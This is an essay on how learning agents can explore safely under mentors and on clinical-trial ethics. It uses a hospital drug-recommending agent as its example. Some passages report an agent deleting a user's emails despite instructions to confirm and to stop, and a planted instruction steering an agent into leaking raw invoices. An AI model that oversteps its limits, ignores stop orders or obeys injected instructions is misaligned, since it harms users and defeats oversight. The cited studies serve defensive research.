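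Animals are in a sense medicine's simulators. Researchers don't have to program an animal's biology, so animal tests can reveal harms that no researcher thought of. But animals can differ from people in ways that affect whether a drug is harmful. In 1993, researchers at the United States National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients. After weeks of treatment, seven developed liver failure, which animal studies had not predicted, and five died.

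Waghmare and Sufi's own experiments have a gap of this kind. They tested recovery on artificial files and databases that no outsider could see, so they could check whether the old text came back but not whether someone had already read the new text.

Failure in a simulator is thus usually more informative than success, because even an agent that saves every simulated patient has only passed the tests its developers knew how to write. If an agent kills simulated patients, it should not treat real ones until someone has explained the deaths.

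### Asking someone who knows

A mentor can supply knowledge that nobody has managed to put into a simulator, but it is hard to decide when the agent should ask. It should ask often enough to limit the risk of irreversible harm, but not so often that the mentor is effectively doing the job.

Kosoy's algorithm settles this by reasoning about what the mentor might do. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, would choose in each state. The agent then proceeds as follows:

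1. Like the agent derived from Thompson's rule, it draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and keeps it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. In each round it picks the action that would be best in the long run if that hypothesis were true.
3. It checks the action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor would sometimes take this action in this state under all of them, the agent takes it. If the advisor never would under even one of them, the agent delegates, and the advisor acts instead.
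4. It observes the new state, and the advisor's choice if it delegated, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. It strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent rules out the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 3 until the next draw. If no action passes, it delegates.

The agent relies on both of Kosoy's conditions on the advisor. Because the advisor never enters a trap, the agent can treat anything the advisor might do as safe. Because the advisor takes a best action with probability above some minimum ε, the agent will sooner or later see one. A doctor who always gave the usual drug would meet the first condition, but the agent could never learn from that doctor that a better drug was safe.

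Suppose that two hypotheses remain and are equally probable. Under A, the new drug is better and the senior doctor gives it to one stable patient in five. Under B, it is dangerous and the doctor never gives it. Both predict the same results from the usual drug. Whenever the agent draws A, it wants to give the new drug, but B is still on the list and so it delegates. If the doctor then gives the new drug, that eliminates B, and from then on the agent may give the drug itself. If the doctor chooses the usual drug ten times in a row, the probability of A falls to

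$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{1+0.8^{10}} \approx 0.097$$

With η at 10%, the agent strikes off A and gives up on the new drug. This may be a mistake, since a doctor who fits A would produce such a run about 11% of the time. Here the agent would only miss a benefit, but with other hypotheses it could strike off the one that correctly predicts a trap. Kosoy calls these calculated risks. Averaged over *N* hypotheses, the chance of striking off the true one is at most η(*N* − 1).

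The agent delegates less over time because delegating gives it information. Its initial uncertainty is ln *N*, and each delegation is expected to reduce this by at least an amount proportional to ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln *N*/(ηε). With the settings adjusted to the discount factor γ, total regret grows at most like (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations at most like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, the agent in effect looks about 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constant factors, its total regret is then at most about 1,000, a tenth of the reward it could have earned, and it delegates at most about 10 times.

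The constants in Kosoy's worst-case bound on regret are large, though. With ten hypotheses, three actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, the bound has a constant factor of at least 74, even if the one constant Kosoy leaves unspecified equals 1. The bound then exceeds the largest possible loss unless the agent looks at least about 30 million steps ahead. A hospital would need far more than ten hypotheses, and one of them would have to be true.

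### Asking when the case looks unfamiliar

The approach that Plaut and colleagues proposed in 2024 needs no list of possible worlds. The agent asks when its situation is unlike the ones in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. This rests on an assumption they call local generalisation. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *s*, and let π(*s*) be what the mentor would do there. Then for any two situations *s* and *s′*,

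$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

where *L* is a constant and the right-hand side grows with the distance between the situations. If the agent uses advice from a similar case, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by no more than *L* times that distance. In a sequel from 2025, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the two spots would not really be similar, and a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it does need to recognise when a case is far from anything it has seen.

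Local generalisation and a flawless mentor still do not guarantee safety. The 2024 paper proves that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of cases, its chance of causing a catastrophe in the worst environments approaches 1 over time. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Advice about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent can only guess in any section where it has never asked.

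Suppose there are a million sections, 100 million steps and 100,000 questions, with *L* = 1. The agent can ask in at most a tenth of the sections, so it guesses wrongly in about 45 million steps. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 4 million, but the chance of getting through all of them is about *e*^(−11.25), or roughly one in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have got through.

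The positive theorem excludes mentors this erratic by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if no mistake were fatal. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of policies the mentor might be following, and adjusts the weights by asking the mentor at random moments. Before acting, it also finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the run gets longer, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

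The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and endlessly many states. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

over *T* steps, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The agent has to cover the space of situations with examples, and that space grows very quickly with *n*. Without constants, a million steps take about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1, about 534,000 when *n* is 10 and about 934,000 when *n* is 100. A patient's chart easily has 100 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and expect that earlier records would reduce the number of questions a good deal. They also assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, though reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is still an unsolved problem.

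The theorems show that an agent can learn safely from a good mentor and gradually stop needing one, but they don't yet give a hospital a number it could rely on.

### Mentors who are wrong, late or inattentive

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's performance, so an agent that faithfully copies a bad doctor has no regret. They suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if no nearly always safe mentor exists. Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but the proof fails if the advisor makes one fatal mistake. If a tired doctor once gives a dangerous combination of drugs, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the doctor would never give it. The agent then treats the combination as safe in that state, and if the damage takes months to show, it may prescribe the combination to many patients before then.

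The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent must act. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how long code written by AI agents waited for human review, following 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each programmer's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. A software project can tolerate that delay, but a patient in a critical state may need a decision sooner.

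The same reviewers became more lenient. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Better code could explain some of this, and the study did not measure code quality directly. But approvals of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation.

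*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Evidently, an instruction to ask does not ensure that an agent waits for approval. Yan then tested what people do when a mechanism makes the agent wait. In total, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones.

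Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When an excessive action came back to them under those rules, they approved it 66.8% of the time. They approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet 59% of the time, compared with 35% among people who decided on every action. The rule-setters had seen fewer requests, so the number of prompts can't explain their leniency. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already been careful. The comparison is imperfect because they saw only the actions that their own rules returned to them.

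Some approvals go wrong because the request leaves out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary.

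Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve 960 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. With a screen that spelled out the combined consequence, it was 24.2%, though the difference between the last two could be chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the best screen. At that pace, the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional example would take one person about 290 hours.

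Even a reviewer who lets through 24.2% of catastrophic actions is far from the flawless advisor in Kosoy's theorem. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with a 0.1% risk each, such a reviewer would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 36.8% to 78.5%. A doctor might be more careful than the volunteers, who had nothing at stake, but might also become less attentive after reviewing many requests in a day.

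Many users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

These failures are a reason to sort actions by whether they can be undone. An agent that asks only about steps it can't undo leaves its mentor fewer decisions and more time for each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that the prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action. Software can also refuse some requests before anyone sees them. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automatic monitor that traced where each file's contents came from cut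 the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### When nobody knows

This helps only if the mentor knows the answer. A doctor who has never seen the new drug used can offer only a well-informed guess, and if the agent follows it, the agent is carrying out the doctor's experiment. The patient faces the same risk as before, though it may now be clearer who is responsible.

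*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that cannot ask for help. In each case, it can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy does well in the most familiar case, and that the reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from that case. If the reward in the familiar case is 0.5 and *L* is 0.1, committing at distance 2 earns at least 0.3, while committing at distance 50 could lose 4.5. The agent can therefore explore cases close to the familiar one, where any loss is small, and abstain in distant ones.

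Liaw and Plaut prove that this lets the average regret shrink to zero when the cases keep coming from one fixed distribution. They also prove that the caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on its first case can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar cases are common enough.

The model requires abstaining to be safe, but a patient with a severe infection can die while the agent does nothing. When the agent abstains, it also doesn't learn what committing would have done. If every case is very different from familiar ones, Liaw and Plaut show that no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret, and they advise the agent to abstain every time. For a drug unlike any that people have taken before, that advice would mean never giving it to the first patient.

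## Whether there is enough doubt to justify exploring

Doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, but in a randomised trial chance decides who gets which treatment. A doctor who thinks the new drug is better must accept that half of the patients will receive the other one. A hospital program creates the same conflict whenever it explores by recommending a drug that doesn't currently look best.

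Medical ethics usually treats exploring as acceptable if there is enough doubt about which treatment is better. Ethicists disagree about whose doubt counts, and some think doubt is the wrong test.

### The doctor's doubt and the profession's

The legal scholar Charles Fried gave an influential answer in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. If a doctor doesn't know which of two treatments is better for a patient, the doctor can assign one at random without knowingly giving the patient worse care. Fried called this uncertainty equipoise. According to *In the Literature* (2004), his version leaves the judgment entirely to the individual doctor.

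Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that such a balance is "overwhelmingly fragile", since the slightest evidence upsets it. For example, suppose one patient takes each drug, and only the one on the new drug recovers. Calculated as in the example of Thompson's rule, the probability that the new drug is better rises from 50% to 5/6, or about 83%. A doctor who had to consider each drug equally likely to be better would stop the trial after these two patients. If the true cure rates are 30% and 45%, the first two patients' outcomes differ 48% of the time, and about a third of those differences favour the worse drug. A conventional trial would need roughly 160 patients on each drug to have a good chance of detecting the difference in cure rates.

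The balance may be lost before the first patient enrols, because whatever made the new drug worth testing already counts in its favour. Freedman describes a breast cancer trial that failed to recruit enough patients, largely because the doctors running it already preferred one treatment. Hiding the early results from doctors doesn't solve the problem. Freedman likens a doctor who agrees to this to one who doesn't call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

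Freedman therefore looked for doubt in the profession instead of in the individual doctor. Under his test, which he called clinical equipoise, researchers may start a trial if expert clinicians have no consensus about which treatment is better, and if a successful trial would probably settle the matter. Freedman imagines researchers telling an ethics committee that they would want the new drug for their own families. He thinks the trial may still go ahead, as long as the researchers accept that competent colleagues prefer the usual drug, because the patient could just as easily have seen one of those colleagues.

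The test rules out a trial of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, because no experts supported it. It also rules out a trial under conditions so artificial that practising doctors would ignore the result.

### Whether research is a kind of treatment

Miller and Brody argued in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) that researchers should abandon clinical equipoise because the ethics of research and the ethics of treatment are fundamentally different. They developed the argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (Miller and Brody, 2007). A doctor treating a patient judges what is best for that person. No good doctor would choose a drug at random or give it without knowing what it was, yet many trials require both. So either these trials are always wrong, or researchers do not owe their subjects exactly what doctors owe their patients.

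Miller and Brody also point out that equipoise combines two separate requirements. The first is that researchers do not already know the answer to their question, which nobody disputes. The second is that no subject gets a treatment known to be inferior. Suppose researchers compare a new antidepressant with a placebo. The trial meets the first requirement, since nobody knows whether the new drug will do better, but doctors already have antidepressants that work, so the placebo group gets inferior treatment. Miller and Brody think such a trial can still be ethical.

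Miller and Brody's most persuasive examples are studies in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. This makes well people ill, and disagreement among experts can't make that good medical care. Miller and Brody still accept such studies if they have scientific merit, a committee approves them, and the volunteers consent and are carefully monitored. They note that researchers typically use infections that clear up on their own or that drugs can completely cure.

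Franklin Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with the question of whether a study exploits its subjects. Research exists to benefit future patients, but subjects have protections that no benefit to others can override. If the subjects' own possible benefits do not make up for a risk, the study may proceed only if a committee judges that the risk is not excessive and that the knowledge gained justifies it. In 2007 Paul Miller and Weijer replied that this alternative falls short in several ways. One obvious gap is that it has no rule for deciding when a risk is excessive. Franklin Miller and Brody call their own account of exploitation thin.

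Other critics would replace the duty to give the best treatment with a simpler standard. The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected gain so that others could learn something valuable. Arthur Schafer relied on consent, since a patient may value the options differently from the doctor. Freedman answered that very ill patients may not feel so altruistic, and that doctors should not offer a treatment they consider inferior just because the patient might agree to it. The last point seems too strong when drugs have different side effects, since patients may know best which side effects they would rather live with.

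In *Rehabilitating Equipoise*, Miller and Weijer (2003) defend a revised version of equipoise that treats Fried's and Freedman's tests as compatible. A committee can use Freedman's to decide whether a trial may start, and a doctor can use Fried's to decide whether to enrol a particular patient. But this brings back some of the original problem, because if one doctor firmly recommends drug A and another drug B, neither may offer the patient a place in the trial that would show who is right.

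London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, instead justifies the test by equal regard, which means that researchers may not care less about some people's interests in order to help others or advance science. This avoids part of Miller and Brody's objection, because it doesn't depend on the researcher acting as the subject's doctor. It also suits learning agents better, because a program doesn't have a doctor's professional duties, but the people who deploy it can still owe every patient equal regard.

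### Procedures that only produce knowledge

Trials often include extra blood samples, scans or lumbar punctures that nobody expects to help the subject. Equipoise can't justify these, because no expert would recommend them as treatment. Weijer and Paul Miller therefore want ethics committees to judge each procedure separately. Relias Media's *Component analysis is latest model for IRB review process, particularly with kids* traces the early roots of this approach, called component analysis, to a group that Freedman led. Under component analysis, a treatment must meet the test of clinical equipoise, while a procedure done only for research must carry as little risk as possible and produce knowledge worth that risk.

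The main effect of assessing each procedure separately is that the benefit of one cannot justify the risk of another. Suppose a new cancer drug might give subjects an extra year of life, and the researchers add a liver biopsy that kills one person in 10,000. Subjects could have the drug without the biopsy, so the researchers need a separate reason for the biopsy, even if the trial as a whole looks good for subjects. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* argues that committees can miss such risks when they review a protocol in the conventional way.

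Miller and Brody think the double standard is incoherent. In one of their examples, patients with depression go without treatment for six weeks while researchers scan their brains. In another, patients take a placebo for six weeks in a trial of a new drug. Both groups risk getting worse, yet a committee using component analysis might allow the scans and forbid the placebo. This is a good objection to using two standards for the same harm. Committees can still keep a separate account of risks that bring the subject no compensating benefit, and Miller and Brody also want them to identify such risks.

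Many learning algorithms merge these accounts. They score each action by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, then take the action with the highest score. Suppose an agent estimates that drug A cures 30% of patients and drug B cures 25%, and adds 10 points to B because it has seldom tried B. It prescribes B, with a score of 35. Only the 25 points reflect this patient's expected benefit, since the other 10 are for the benefit to later patients. A designer who applied component analysis would keep the two numbers separate and let the agent prescribe B only if some informed experts would prescribe it to this patient anyway. If the agent proposed an extra blood test only to gather information, the designer would ask whether the information justified the needle stick.

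### Whether an agent's own uncertainty counts

A learning agent often produces a probability, such as the 83% above, that could be taken as a measure of doubt. Fried's test, taken literally, would stop such an agent from exploring almost at once. Relaxing the test to let the agent explore whatever it is unsure about would permit far too much, because an agent that has not learned anything yet is unsure about everything. It might give a 50% chance that a tenfold overdose works better than the normal dose, because its data doesn't cover overdoses. Doctors know that the overdose doesn't work better, so the agent's uncertainty is no reason to try it on a patient.

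Freedman's test avoids this because it requires doubt among people who know the available evidence. He remarks that doctors earn their licences by showing that they have acquired the profession's knowledge, not by being good at guessing.

The agent may sometimes have evidence that the experts lack, such as a pattern it has found in a million patient records. Its developers can then publish the evidence, and if it is good, at least some experts should come to favour the new treatment. If nobody can check the evidence, the agent's preference is like a doctor's hunch, which Freedman gives no weight, however strong it is. Requiring evidence that others can check will delay some good treatments. That seems reasonable when a mistake could kill someone, and less reasonable when the agent is choosing between two harmless creams.

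London adds a rule against "impermissible gambles". If it would be wrong to give a patient a drug outright when a better one is available, it is also wrong to give the patient a small chance of getting the worse drug. One common exploration method breaks this rule because the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but one time in 100 picks at random from all possible actions. With 50 drugs to choose from and 100,000 prescriptions, about 20 patients would get whichever drug is most dangerous for them.

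To follow London's rule, the designer would list the drugs that at least some informed experts would recommend for each kind of patient, and the agent would explore only within that list. An ethics committee could approve the list in advance as the agent's range of actions. What share of patients should get each drug is a separate dispute.

Freedman also requires that a trial be likely to settle the disagreement. An agent that tries a new drug on one patient a year exposes people to very little risk, but it will probably never produce enough evidence to change anyone's mind, so those few patients would take the risk for nothing.

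### What a single probability hides

Critics of trials with adaptive allocation argue that equipoise ends once the odds of assignment move away from 50:50, and that from then on some patients get a drug already judged to be worse. This argument seems to treat the whole study as one rational agent and the current odds as its beliefs.

London thinks this misreads the odds, which he would treat as the share of experts who favour each treatment. If 70 experts out of 100 favour the new drug, a patient who sees one of the 100 at random has a 70% chance of getting it. The other 30 still favour the usual drug and would prescribe it outside the trial. So even at 70:30, every patient in the trial gets a treatment that some competent doctors consider best.

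One could reply that the hospital should average the experts' opinions and act on the result. London objects that the average can behave in ways that none of the experts would. His example is the weather in Beijing, which no doctor would consult before treating a patient in New York. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that the new drug is better and a 90% chance that Beijing is hot today, while another gives both a 10% chance. Each regards the two questions as unrelated. The averaged agent gives the new drug a 50% chance, but if it learns that Beijing is hot, this becomes

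$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.9\times0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1\times0.1)}{\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1)} = 0.82$$

The averaged agent in effect assumes that an expert who was right about the weather is probably right about the drug, which is a poor reason to change a prescription.

London also thinks disagreement is useful, because a profession whose members all change their minds together can easily settle on a wrong answer after a run of chance results. This is a particular danger with AI. If a hospital chain used one program in place of the judgment of 100 doctors who disagree with each other, the disagreement would disappear even though the evidence had not changed.

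Experts can also disagree in different ways. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, place each expert on a scale from 0% (certain that the standard treatment is better) to 100% (certain that the new one is). A trial is fair to its subjects only if a reasonable minority of experts falls on each side of 50%, though they do not say how large this minority must be. The trial must also be likely to produce useful knowledge, which depends on how the experts' opinions are distributed.

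If all the experts' estimates are close to 50%, they may have good evidence that the treatments are equally good, so a trial would be a waste. Or they may know almost nothing, in which case they could learn more from laboratory work, at less risk. If their estimates are spread evenly across the whole scale, the science is probably too immature for one trial to settle much.

If experts are firmly divided over which treatment is better, a trial is fair and valuable, but it may come too late to persuade them. In 1970, a well-run trial gave strong evidence that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors who used it were not convinced. London and colleagues think the best time for a large trial is earlier, when most experts still mildly prefer the standard treatment and a few have good reasons to be enthusiastic about the new one.

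An agent that reports only an average of 50% cannot distinguish between experts who are all unsure, experts whose opinions are scattered, and experts split into two opposing groups. Even a single expert's number doesn't show how large a benefit the expert expects. As London and colleagues note, 90% confidence in a drug can reflect near-certainty about a small benefit or some hope of a cure. Confidence that an action will cause harm likewise doesn't show how severe the harm would be.

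### Equal on average, but only one can kill

Suppose that patients with a chronic illness live ten more years on the usual drug, and that a new drug has a 20% chance of being toxic, in which case everyone who takes it dies within days. If it is safe, everyone who takes it lives 12.5 more years. The expected survival on the new drug is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 years, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the drugs, even though only the new one could kill the patient within days.

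Now compare two panels of ten experts. On one, all ten put the risk of toxicity at 20%. On the other, eight are sure the drug is safe and two are sure it is toxic. An agent that averages their opinions gets 20% both times. The ethical tests give different results:

| Test | All ten say 20% | Eight say safe, two say toxic |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own doubt | Trial allowed only if the doctor cares about nothing but expected years | Not allowed, since every doctor has a firm preference |
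| Doubt among experts | Allowed only if the experts care about nothing but expected years | Allowed if both camps are reasonable |
| Reasonable risk without exploitation | Depends on whether the committee finds the risk excessive | Depends on the same judgment |
| Total benefit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Consent | Allowed if the patient agrees | Allowed if the patient agrees |

Most doctors would probably prefer ten fairly certain years to a drug that carries a one-in-five chance of death this week. If all ten experts on the first panel prefer the usual drug for this reason, Freedman's test forbids the trial. The test allows the trial with the second panel, so the new drug passes more easily when two experts are certain that it kills people.

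The test is weak because it depends on whether there are reasonable experts on each side, and not on what happens to patients if one side is right. If the two dissenters thought only that the drug was useless, patients who took it could switch back later, but in this case the patients would be dead if the dissenters were right. When a credible minority expects irreversible harm, disagreement alone doesn't seem enough to justify a trial. Researchers should first try to settle the question without patients, for example with toxicity tests designed to convince both camps, and expose very few people if they then go ahead.

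Looking only at total benefit is much worse. Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting, and the hospital can give the drug to one of them before deciding whether to treat the rest. This increases the expected total years of life as long as the chance of toxicity is below about 99.6%. At that level, the first patient would almost certainly die, but a 0.4% chance of 2.5 more years for each of the other 999 makes up for the loss. Miller and Brody's protections for subjects are meant to block this kind of reasoning, although they do not specify the chance of toxicity at which a committee should refuse.

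The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, singles out irreversible harm in its rule on placebos. The version that Nardini quotes permits a placebo for compelling scientific reasons, but only if it does not expose patients to "any risk of serious or irreversible harm". This condition applies to patients who get a placebo or no treatment, not to those who get the experimental drug. Researchers could never test a new drug if they first had to rule out every such risk.

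### The cost of leaving a better option untried

The usual treatment can also end in irreversible harm. In the severe infection example, the usual drug cures 30 patients in 100. If every patient who is not cured dies, 70 die. The new drug cures 45, so 55 die, three of them killed by the drug itself. An agent forbidden to risk killing anyone with a drug would avoid those three deaths, but 15 more patients would die overall. The designer has to count the irreversible harm under every option, including carrying on as before.

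People tend to notice only some of these deaths. If an experimental drug kills a patient, people know who died, and there may be an inquiry. Nobody can identify the 15 patients who would have lived if the hospital had used the better drug. A committee or developer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to explore too little.

Refusing to run a trial may not keep patients away from the risky treatment. In the 1990s, many doctors treated advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Others thought this was more likely to do harm than good. London points out that if every doctor favored one treatment or the other, Fried's test would have forbidden the trial needed to find out which was better, and patients would have kept getting whichever treatment their doctor believed in. London makes the same point about stopping a trial at the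 first sign of a difference. Doctors who are not yet convinced will keep prescribing the drug that seems worse, so their patients will run the same risk without anyone learning from it.

These arguments support more exploration where experts already disagree, but no hospital can test everything they disagree about. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will make new hypotheses almost free while experiments remain expensive. Clinical trials also need volunteers, who are limited in number. If AI systems proposed 1,000 promising drugs, experts might reasonably disagree about most of them, so equipoise would not help a hospital choose which to test.

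Total benefit is more useful for this choice. Suppose a hospital can recruit for only one of two trials that need the same number of volunteers and carry the same risk. The first drug has a 10% chance of raising the cure rate by five percentage points in a disease that affects 100,000 people a year. The second has a 50% chance of raising it by 15 points in a disease that affects 1,000. The expected gains are 500 and 75 extra cures a year, so the hospital should test the first drug, even though experts are more evenly divided about the second.

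## Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it

The patients who enrol will bear most of the risk whichever drug the hospital tests, and some people will bear risk without enrolling. An exploring agent can harm four groups of people, and trial ethics protects some of them much more than others.

| Group | Hospital program | Email agent | Main protection in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The hospital and the developer | The company that runs the agent | Few, since operators choose the risk and answer for it |
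| User | The doctor who gets the recommendation | The employee whose inbox it manages | Information and training |
| Person acted on | The patient | Someone who receives its messages | Consent, withdrawal, fair selection, compensation |
| Bystander | A relative who catches the patient's infection | A client whose details it leaks | Disputed |

The groups can overlap. An employee who tells an email agent to clear out old messages is both its user and the person it acts on. But the employee can accept risks only on their own behalf, so their agreement to risk losing messages doesn't cover the risk that the agent sends a client's medical records to a stranger.

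### What trial ethics asks for

Informed consent means that a person freely agrees to take part in a study after researchers explain it, its risks and the alternatives. The hospital would have to tell patients that its program sometimes recommends a drug partly to find out what it does, and that the drug might kill them. Learning makes informed consent harder, because the program's behavior may change after staff describe it. The hospital could ask patients to accept a stated maximum risk, such as an estimated 3% chance that the drug kills them, and ask again before the program exceeds it.

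Consent does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Segal and Wendler point out in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (2024) that research regulations set no upper limit on risk for consenting adults, yet most ethics committees find some risks too high. Some commentators defend the committees by arguing that very dangerous studies could undermine public trust. Segal and Wendler reply that trust would suffer only if the public found out, so the argument doesn't explain what is wrong with the risk itself.

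Subjects may also withdraw at any time without penalty. The hospital must therefore be able to treat people without exploring, or patients who refuse would lose their care. Withdrawal prevents further harm but can't undo harm already done. If a single dose can kill, withdrawing after the first dose gives little protection, so the patient's main chance to avoid the risk is to refuse beforehand.

Fair selection means researchers should not choose people because they are poor, powerless or easy to reach. Joh (2025), in *Police Technology Experiments*, argues that police forces break this rule when they try out surveillance software, often in poor communities of colour. She adds that police would never test equipment critical to their own safety this way.

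A learning agent can select patients unfairly without anyone intending it. In many algorithms, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases seen. If the bonus is 1 point for a group with 10,000 patients on record, it is 10 points for a group with 100. The smaller group then gets more exploration per patient, and more of the resulting knowledge.

The Declaration of Helsinki also requires compensation and treatment for subjects injured by research. Federal rules in the United States are weaker. For riskier studies, they only require researchers to tell subjects whether any compensation or treatment is available. Compensation has occasionally reached people outside a study. In the Tuskegee study, the United States Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. From 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two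 grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health department.

Compensation can support a dead patient's family, but it can't undo the harm to the patient. Having to pay it gives the operator a reason to be careful. If the new drug kills three patients in 100 and the hospital owes $2 million for each death, it must set aside $60,000 per patient treated. That cost could deter the hospital from using it even if the drug saves 15 more patients in every 100 overall than the usual drug, because the hospital owes nothing for deaths on the usual drug. A public fund could pay the families without deterring the hospital, but it would also give the hospital less reason to be careful.

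### When researchers may go ahead without consent

An American ethics committee can waive consent if a study carries only minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means that the possible harms are no more likely or serious than those of daily life or routine examinations. A program that compares two appointment reminders could qualify, but not one whose actions each carry a 0.1% chance of killing someone.

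A one-in-a-million chance of death might pass the test, since people accept similar risks on a long car journey. But the test covers only the risk to each person, and an agent can act on very many people. In a trial with 300 subjects, that risk would almost certainly kill nobody. If an agent imposed it once on each of ten million people, about ten would die. A committee that reviews an agent should therefore limit the expected number of deaths as well as the risk per person.

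Consent is also difficult in cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals, wards or villages to a treatment. A patient can't easily opt out of a new method of cleaning a shared ward, and a person in a building can't easily opt out of ventilation changes made by an agent. This difficulty helps to show that getting consent is impracticable, but a waiver of consent normally still requires that the risk be minimal. SACHRP recommended in 2016 that researchers treat everyone exposed in a cluster trial as a subject, including people about whom they collect no data.

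Emergency research is the main case in which American rules allow serious risk without consent. The patients must have a life-threatening condition for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and be unable to consent in time. The study must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the communities involved, publicise the study in advance and set up an independent data monitoring committee. Steel (2026) explains in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that the FDA expects researchers to consider what communities tell them but not necessarily to follow it.

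The hospital's program might meet these conditions for unconscious patients, since the usual drug fails 70 patients in 100. So the possibility of irreversible harm doesn't always rule out exploring without consent. The justification is that the person is already in grave danger and the experiment might save them. It doesn't extend to an email agent or a test car, and it never covers bystanders, because they have no illness that the experiment could treat.

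### People outside the experiment

Under the main American rules, a person is a research subject if researchers obtain information about them by interacting with them, or use private information that identifies them. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the report of a government workshop, gives the example of a university that wants to test recycled water in dormitory bathrooms. The residents consent and know not to drink the water, but a visitor might not know. The visitor is exposed to the same water but isn't a subject, because the researchers aren't studying visitors.

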